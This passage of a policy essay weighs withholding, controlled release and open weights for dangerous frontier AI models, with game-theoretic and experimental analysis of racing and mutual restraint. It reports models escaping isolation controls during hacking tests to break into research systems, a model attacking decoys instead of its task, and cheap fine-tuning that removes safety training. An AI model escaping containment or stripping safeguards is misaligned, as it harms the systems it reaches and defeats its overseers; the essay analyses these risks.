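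The claim is a good reason only if the other release is very likely, doesn't depend on what this developer does, and will do less harm if this developer goes first. If each of the other four had a 50 per cent chance of releasing, the chance that at least one would is 94 per cent, which might be high enough. Going first could reduce the harm if it gave defenders time to prepare. But this is a reason to give the model to defenders, and only a weak reason for a release that gives it to attackers at the same time.

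Bostrom and colleagues tell the story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists could discover the same thing, but he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

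Rotblat was right that others could make his discovery, but he later judged that he had been wrong about what they would do with it. A frontier developer can make the same mistake. Anthropic expected rivals to have Mythos-class models soon and thought they might release them without safeguards. The case for going first depends on both forecasts, and the second could be wrong even if the first is right.

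### What withheld models do inside a company

The main objection to withholding a model is that the company still uses it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could hack. It gave them fewer safeguards than its public models have so that it could measure their full ability, Business Standard explained. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model used only internally. OpenAI has since deactivated that model, according to Fortune (2026).

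Withholding the research model from customers did nothing to prevent the attack, but releasing it would not have made anyone safer either. Every model is used inside the company before its release, and OpenAI would have tested this one in much the same way. Internal use therefore needs strong safeguards of its own.

OpenAI says its later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, customers were using models under tighter control than the ones the company's own researchers were testing. OpenAI now accepts that a model could act without permission during internal development as well as after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, before anyone in the company can use them.

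OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, adding decoys that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked them. The improvement may be fragile, because Digital Trends reported that its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at staying within the limits that users set. OpenAI's head of safety systems told reporters that the company sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. A model that never leaves the company might only have to meet a lower standard.

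Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, suggested in September 2026 that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. He thought AI research itself was unlikely to slow down, according to Outlook India. Withholding them would keep the strongest hacking tools away from most criminals. It would also be easier to check than a limit on research, because releases, unlike training runs, are public.

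However, it would do nothing about accidents like the one in July. A company could also use its hidden models to build better ones, so the gap between what it had and what the public knew about would keep growing. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond thinks this could happen without any agreement. He extrapolated from recent release dates to a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, and suspected that by then companies would keep new models private by default, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. (The extrapolation is a simple one, and Hammond himself doubted whether daily releases would make sense.)

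Musk had proposed in July that developers let competitors check their models for security risks before release. Outside reviewers might well notice something the developer had missed. But competitors would also see what the model could do, and they would have a commercial interest in delaying it. And because the review would come before release, a model that a company never meant to release might not be reviewed at all. Musk's September suggestion would work better alongside the independent evaluators Amodei proposed that month, who could examine a model while it was still in training.

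### The case for open weights

Withholding and controlled release both leave the developer in charge of a powerful technology, and many people fear this as much as they fear misuse. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that people inside and outside AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many feared letting a few people build AGI and choose its values. Musk gave this fear as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. Bostrom quotes him as saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have more power than everyone else.

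Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a fuller case for open release in his 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that large institutions running open models could hold small malicious groups in check because the institutions would have far more computing power. He also thought secrecy would fail, since America's adversaries are good at espionage and a model's weights fit on a small drive. He argued that a world of closed models would probably leave the best ones with a few big companies and those adversaries, while universities and small firms went without.

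Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, also said that secrecy gives only temporary protection. He told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that it had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. Open models now follow closed ones closely enough that secrecy can at best delay competitors.

Open weights also prevent a developer or its government from cutting off users' access to a model. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 to comply with a US government order, every customer lost the model. If the weights had been open, customers could have kept running it on their own machines. A hospital or a government outside the United States may reasonably prefer a weaker model that no one can switch off.

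Outsiders who have a model's weights can examine how it works instead of only seeing its answers. Bostrom thinks safety research may gain more from outside help than capabilities research does. Developers find it easier to fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, and outsiders have less reason to share their optimism. *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness* reviews the more general argument that secrecy in technology is tempting in the short term but harmful in the long term.

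Publishing weights may spread power less widely than its supporters hope. Bostrom points out that if everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computing power gains the advantage. That would favour governments and rich companies, although a single laboratory would find it harder to dominate through a secret discovery. He also doubts that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same code could all have the same flaw.

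### Measuring the added danger

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics of open release should measure its marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what already exists, but often don't. A model may be able to help with a crime, for example, that people could commit just as easily with a search engine or a closed model.

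To estimate the risk an open model adds, researchers should first specify the threat and who might carry it out. They should then establish how great the danger is without the model and how well existing defences work. They need this baseline before they can show what the model adds and how easily society could defend against it. They should also state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. Those studies could still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

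OpenAI followed similar reasoning before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger one to be as good as possible at hacking and dangerous biology, to see what a determined attacker could achieve. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and only slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would add little danger.

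A Mythos-class model could fail this test in 2026 even if earlier models passed. If no open model can yet find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, publishing the first one that can would add a great deal of danger, so the test would count against it.

The test can also miss danger that builds up gradually. Suppose each new open model increases the total risk by 2 per cent of the original level. Every developer can truthfully say that it added little risk, but after 20 releases the risk has risen by 40 per cent. The least careful developer also sets the baseline for everyone else, because once it has published a dangerous model, the next one adds little further risk. A regulator could avoid both problems by limiting the total risk as well as each addition.

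### Copies that nobody can recall

Sam Altman explained OpenAI's July 2025 delay of its open model by writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability after the release, or someone adds one with further training, the developer can't correct it in copies that other people hold.

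Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* describes a hypothetical scientist who works out how to build superintelligence but waits until she can make it safe. If she has published her work, someone less scrupulous can download it and build the system immediately, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI develops. This is an extreme form of the unilateralist's curse, because any optimist with enough computing power can act alone.

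Safeguards offer little protection once someone else has the weights. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that further training costing less than $200 could undo the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model. The retrained model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in one test. An attacker can do this without access to the developer's servers, so the developer can't detect the attempt or close the attacker's account.

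Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that people also get round the safeguards on hosted models, and that a thief who steals a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards just as easily. They can also point out that developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data of small models. Later attempts to teach those models the subject were much less successful than attempts on models with ordinary safety training, though the filtered models could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it also has much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

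By July 2025, Zuckerberg had become more cautious about open release. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, though he still wanted to share the benefits widely.

A developer could also publish the weights later, after others have the capability and defenders have had time to prepare. The delay would reduce the marginal risk, and researchers and smaller firms would eventually get the model. But it wouldn't satisfy people who want open weights as protection against concentrated power, since only the developer would have the model when it was most valuable. Bostrom noticed a similar problem with starting out open and closing later. If a developer can change its mind when AI becomes powerful enough to matter, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits.

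## Whether mutual restraint is stable

Developers that withhold a dangerous model, or slow down to make the next one safer, achieve much more if their rivals do the same. But even rivals that want to hold back together may not keep doing so. One may begin to doubt the other, or make progress in secret. One may fall behind and cut corners to catch up, or attack the other's project before it succeeds.

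### Doubt about the rival

A short calculation from the payoffs in RAND's two-country model shows how much trust restraint needs. In that model, the better chance of coming first is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country that races, whatever its rival does. Call this gain *G*. Racing adds the shared cost *c* only if the rival would have held back. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, a country that races gains *G* and expects to lose *pc*. It does better by holding back if

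*p* > *G*/*c*.

With *G* at 16 and *c* at 25, as in the earlier example, the threshold is 64 per cent. A government could prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, think its rival 60 per cent likely to hold back, and still have reason to race.

| Situation | *G* | *c* | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 16 | 25 | 64% |
| Twice the danger | 16 | 50 | 32% |
| Half the advantage from being first | 8 | 25 | 32% |
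| Much less danger | 16 | 10 | No amount is enough |

The last row is the prisoner's dilemma. In the other rows, halving the first-mover advantage helps stabilize mutual restraint as much as doubling the danger does, and is the better option.

The formula relies on RAND's assumption that two racing countries do no more damage than one. If a second racer increased the damage from 25 to 35, a country would have some reason to stay out of the race even when its rival was racing, and the trust it needed would fall to 40 per cent.

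Mutual restraint also requires each government to trust the other. Suppose the United States is 70 per cent sure that China will hold back, but China is only 60 per cent sure of the United States, which is too little for it to take the risk. China then races, contrary to what the United States expected. If the United States learns of China's doubts in time, it races too. Both governments therefore need to see the same evidence that each will hold back, and each needs to know that the other has seen it, so private assurances to one side may not be enough.

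A country with no idea what its rival will do might treat the rival's two choices as equally likely. It then holds back only if *c* is more than twice *G*. Game theorists call the choice that does better under this assumption risk-dominant. Simulated developers who copy one another's successes tend to end up making that choice.

This partly explains why, in the short race that Han and colleagues simulated, developers cut corners until the chance of a disastrous setback reached 78 per cent. Under that game's payoffs, a developer whose rivals play safe does best by playing safe too once the chance reaches about 67 per cent. Between those two figures, developers could all hold back, but racing is the safer bet for any developer unsure of what the others will do.

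In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled the same race among developers that compete only with their neighbours in a network. The results hardly changed when all developers had the same number of neighbours, but unsafe development became much less common when a few had many rivals and most had only a few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected firms. Their networks had at least 100 developers, so the finding may not apply to the handful of developers at the frontier.

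### Hidden progress

A country or company that rightly trusts its rival at first may still lose out if the rival later speeds up in secret. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms can slow down without a government forcing them to, and how secrecy affects whether they can.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, the fastest possible. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as researchers and institutions learn to handle more capable AI. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk per unit of time may increase with how far above it the firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If a firm pauses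 when its model is already above the threshold, the model stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β. The firms can both race at full speed, or they can both advance at speed *g* and stay exactly on the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh call the second option pacing.

The result is simplest to explain if the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant, λ:

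| Disaster rate | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the disaster rate is lower than that, racing is worth the risk and neither firm would keep a promise to pace. A firm that slows down alone loses more profit growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only at a higher disaster rate. Even then, only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, since the risk comes from the most advanced model.

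In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective disaster rate of 0.9, two equal firms on the threshold each get 0.40 from pacing forever and 0.345 from racing forever, relative to their initial rate of profit, so both would prefer to pace. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. It is slightly better off racing, so the race can persist even though both firms know they would do better if both paced.

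Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the risk of disaster is greater and firms are more patient. Faster safety progress helps because a firm gives up less speed by staying on the threshold. An agreement that would have held early can fail later, because once capabilities are far above the threshold, the leader would have to wait so long for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing.

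Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, a fixed time during which a firm's new capability stays hidden and affects neither profits nor risk. Each firm promises to pace until it sees evidence that its rival has raced, and then to race. A cheater can race for the length of the lag, *L*, before its rival notices. By then, it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which the rival can't close if both race afterward. A longer lag makes cheating more profitable because it gives the cheater a larger lead.

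The paper's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing remains stable, assuming the growth rates from its example, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| Disaster rate λ | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Openness therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. If racing is safe enough, firms will race however open they are, and they can sustain pacing without seeing each other's work if racing is dangerous enough. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

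A company could shorten the lag by releasing its models sooner, or by letting outsiders measure its internal models and promptly report how capable they are. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an evaluator such as METR, a research organisation, working inside the company. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes could do this, but they would have to report to rivals as well as regulators, because a Chinese developer would learn nothing from reports that went only to Anthropic and the US government.

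Information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team chooses only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to one another, and information then deters cheating. Which effect would be stronger in practice probably depends on whether developers have agreed on a pace they can check.

Real developers don't know where the safety threshold is, and they disagree about how fast it is rising. A firm that thinks the danger is close to zero falls in the first row of the table of disaster rates, whatever its rivals believe. Hidden capability is also harmless in the model, but the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased AI model. On the other hand, the model's firms care only about losing their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

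### Falling behind

In these models, players calculate their best move correctly. Real people under pressure may not, and may cut corners simply because they see a rival pulling ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this by having pairs of people play rival technology companies online. They analysed the choices of 338 people. (The Future of Life Institute helped fund the research.)

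In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who got furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

A winner who had been unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of a setback that would wipe out all the points from the race. This maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner who had been unsafe half the time faced half the maximum, and losers faced no risk at all. Players also earned points in each round:

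| Player's points | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A single round is what game theorists call a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by developing unsafely whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players also do better than two safe ones, so neither has a reason to want mutual restraint.

The dilemma appears only when the risk accumulates over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can each expect 59 points, with 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback, so mutual safety is better once the maximum risk is above about 13 per cent. Two unsafe players can each expect 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 per cent, and 7 when it is 90 per cent.

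If players had to commit to one course for the whole race, both higher risks would make it a coordination game. The payoffs imply that a player would need to be about 68 per cent sure of a safe rival when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, but only 3 per cent sure when it was 90. Yet people behaved almost identically in the two groups:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|
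| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose safety more often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how that person played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted.

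The players may not have been ignoring the danger, because they could change course every round. A small breach can be very tempting when a tiny lead wins everything. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a player who is unsafe once wins the whole prize by half a step. Even in the 90 per cent group, this brings only a 10 per cent risk of a setback.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. In a statistical model that also accounted for each player's first move and position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. A player who would otherwise choose unsafely 50 per cent of the time would then do so about 70 per cent of the time.

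The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with odds of an unsafe choice that were about a quarter lower. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out players' first moves. But among players who had just been unsafe themselves, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers looked for all these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

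Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race with language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The people in the original experiment were unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent.

Claude Sonnet 5's choices, like people's, mostly followed the rival's last move, while GPT-5-nano's depended more on its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was in front or tied for the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it was unsafe less often when it was last (50 per cent) than when it was in front or tied (63 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that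 this reversal is partly because unsafe moves put a player in front. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to its choices.

A model that plays this game may not understand it. Pham and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 per cent of the time. The repetition is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes players reckless.

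Neither study's percentages apply to companies. The players in the first experiment were anonymous strangers who played for a few pounds and couldn't talk or make agreements. Companies have boards, lawyers and reputations, though they also have far more to win. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a cautious player could avoid the danger by staying behind, whereas a real catastrophe might hurt the loser just as much.

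The experiment does add some evidence that unsafe conduct can spread from one player to another even if neither is especially fond of risk. If companies respond the same way, a single lapse could undo an agreement that both wanted to keep.

### Striking first

If a rival's mistake would also harm the state that loses the race, that state can't protect itself by waiting. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this can lead states to deploy AGI even when they expect it to leave them worse off.

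In his model, AGI has a value *V* and works safely with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. Deployment costs *I*, and the winner takes the whole prize. The two states' expected payoffs are then:

- First to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Second: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so a state prefers to go first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Suppose *V* is 20, π is 0.8, *D* is 100 and *I* is 8. The state that goes first can expect −12, and the state that comes second can expect −20. Each would rather be first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

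Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the suicide region. In the example, a state wants to go first once AGI is worth more than 10, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 35. If *D* rises to 1,000, the second threshold rises to 260 and the first stays at 10, so a greater danger widens the range in which states deploy against their own interests. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that doesn't attack can stay at peace, and a more destructive war gives it more reason not to attack.

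Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if this state doesn't. He states this explicitly, and says that his model describes a race already under way, whereas RAND's covers the decision whether to start one. If the rival might hold back, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison. In the example, waiting is better if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the rival will also wait. When *D* is 1,000, that threshold falls to 4 per cent. Both thresholds equal *G*/*c*, where *G* is the net prize of 8 and *c* is the expected harm, 20 in the first case and 200 in the second. A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier if there is a real prospect that the rival will also wait.

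The cancellation also assumes that the rival's AI would be exactly as dangerous as one's own. If the rival would spend longer on safety, raising π from 0.8 to 0.9, the state that waits can expect −10 instead of −20. Waiting is then better than going first, even if the rival is certain to deploy.

But states and companies often believe the opposite about their rivals. If each thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and the other's with probability 0.7, each has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium is *D* multiplied by the difference, here 10, so it grows with the danger. To wait, a state would now need to be 60 per cent sure that its rival would also wait, rather than 40 per cent. However large *D* became, that figure would never fall below a third. Two developers who each think they are the careful one can therefore destabilise restraint,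 even if they agree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because they would not reduce what the winner stands to gain. They might still encourage restraint if both sides saw the same accident and each concluded that the other had become more cautious.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the fear of attack to support restraint. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state that tried to dominate others with superintelligence would face sabotage, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on its data centres. If no state could expect to finish such a project, none would gain much by starting one. They want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

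Such a threat would lower the trust needed in RAND's model. Suppose a country that holds back can cancel a lone racer's advantage half the time, without loss to itself. The average gain from racing then falls from 16 to 8, whether the rival holds back or races. With *c* at 25, a country needs to be only 32 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, instead of 64 per cent.

But sabotage is unlikely to be so easy or reliable. Progress towards superintelligence is harder to detect than a missile launch, because it is gradual and may come from a new algorithm that no satellite can see. An attack on one data centre may only delay a project that has copies of its models elsewhere. A government might also doubt that its rival would bomb a nuclear power over an uncertain danger, and so ignore the threat. If the rival did attack, it could start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear.

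The threat to sabotage a superintelligence project also has a time limit, because the sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines has no such deadline, since it can still retaliate after an attack. The country planning sabotage may have to guess when the project will succeed, so each alarming report gives it a reason to strike now. The other side has a reason to hide its work or spread it out, which lengthens the deployment lag and makes the next report harder to judge.

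Sabotage could therefore make an agreement between states more stable if they can already see each other's largest projects and have settled what is allowed. Otherwise, it probably makes restraint less stable. Only states can use it, and it does not restrain competition between companies in the same country.

### What would make restraint more stable

If racing is too attractive, the payoffs have to change before trust or openness can sustain restraint. This is the case when *c* is below *G* in RAND's model, or when the disaster rate is below Fudenberg and Koh's lower limit. Tan favours making developers liable for harm and sharing the winner's prize. In his example, the runner-up would need about 42 per cent of the prize to close the suicide region, and 49 per cent if *D* were 1,000. A winner with overwhelming power might not honour a promise to share the prize, so sharing benefits before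 anyone has won would be more credible. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive without requiring such a promise, but a race would still be possible.

Prompt disclosure of internal progress reduces what a cheater can gain and gives rivals better grounds for trust. A developer can disclose its progress while keeping the model private. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also help by giving others time to learn of a large advance before it led to another.

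Developers also need a way to respond to a lapse without abandoning the agreement. A threat to race forever deters cheating in theory, but the experiment with human pairs suggests that people are quick to answer one unsafe move with another. If developers first checked what had happened and then kept their response limited and temporary, a false alarm would do less damage. The evidence for this approach is weaker, because participants in the experiment could not explain their moves or agree to a truce.

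Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects is the least promising way to maintain mutual restraint. It requires the same knowledge of those projects as an agreement with inspections, and a mistake could start a war.

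## How long a developer can keep a capability to itself

A developer that can't count on its rivals to hold back has to guess how long it will be the only one with a dangerous capability. The case for early release depends on that time being short.

### How a capability spreads

A capability can spread by theft, disclosure, copying or independent reproduction, and withholding the model blocks only some of these routes:

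| Route | What outsiders get | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The complete model | Small, because the weights are still on the developer's servers |
| Disclosure by insiders or partners | The weights, or the methods behind them | Prevents leaks by partners but not by employees |
| Copying from answers | Usually a weaker model with some of the same skills | Prevents it while no outsider can use the model |
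| Independent reproduction | A rival's own model | None, except that rivals get fewer clues |

Meta lost control of its LLaMA language models through a leak in 2023. It announced the models that February and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. The French developer Mistral also lost control of an older model in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer leaked it. In both cases, outsiders had the weights, which partners in a controlled release never receive.

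Employees can do more damage because they know how the company builds its models. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. The files described the chips and supercomputers Google uses to train AI models, not the models themselves.

No developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read internal discussions among OpenAI's staff the year before, but had not reached the systems where the company built its models. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because a good intelligence service tries not to leave traces and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it.

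### Copying a model from its answers

To copy a model through its answers, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model to respond in the same way. This is called distillation, and developers often do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 teaching the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. But later that year, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, found that such copies imitated ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge or reasoning.

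By 2026, developers were complaining of copying on a much larger scale. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and both companies benefit if governments see Chinese progress as copying. Even if the accusations are true, they don't show how much the copying helped.

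The British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was better at offensive hacking than any earlier open model. But it failed at the hardest levels of a test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, on which the leading US models averaged 76 per cent. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. A copied model might pick up common skills but miss rare ones, which are often the most dangerous.

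It is also hard to tell copying from independent work. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. OpenAI said it had evidence of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek published a paper describing a training method that other researchers could try, and both accounts could be partly right.

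### How far behind open models are

The best-measured part of the wait is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that this gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5 per cent of the resampled results. If the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, the average gap grows to six months.

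Epoch AI thinks even these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The general figure may not hold for hacking, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured separately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The attack AISI describes in most detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert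 about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and the networks have no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking.

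Some measurements agree less closely. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models across five fields and said the gap was widening. The Decoder suspects the agency of having a political agenda and notes that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. CAISI's and Mozilla's results each suit the organisation's own position, but the two also tested different things.

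Later figures are also unsettled. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.3. Its developer, Z.ai, had first given it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). So at least one Chinese rival initially limited access to a dangerous model, but the restrictions ended within about two months.

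The gap in general ability had narrowed by the end of the year. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from a US company, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

Few people can run the largest open models themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that one configuration of Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips, and that the best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scores far lower. For a while, this keeps amateur hackers from running the newest models on their laptops, but it does little to stop a government or a criminal group that can rent the hardware.

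### When the wait begins

These figures measure the time from one public release to another, but a developer's lead begins when it finishes its model. Anthropic had Mythos in February 2026, according to a post by Amodei that Tech Trenches quotes. Selected partners got access in April, and Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general release on 9 June. By 4 November at the latest, an open model had matched Fable 5's general ability on Raschka's measure. That is five months after the general release, seven after the partners got access and about nine after Anthropic had the model. Open models could take longer to reach equal hacking ability.

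Other leading companies reach similar capabilities sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the same month Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Amodei writes that the US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

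However, a competitor with good safeguards doesn't pose the danger that early release is meant to guard against. The relevant period ends when the capability reaches someone who will misuse it or offer it to people who will. That could happen long after a second careful company develops the capability, or long before if someone steals the model.

The measured lag may also underestimate how long a developer could stay ahead with a model it never releases. Open-weight developers could study and query the closed models they caught up with. If copying explains much of their speed, keeping a model internal would lengthen its developer's lead, but secrecy would add little if rivals mostly do their own research with similar chips and published ideas. Nobody has measured the lag behind models that stayed secret, since outsiders can't test them.

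### How well developers protect their weights

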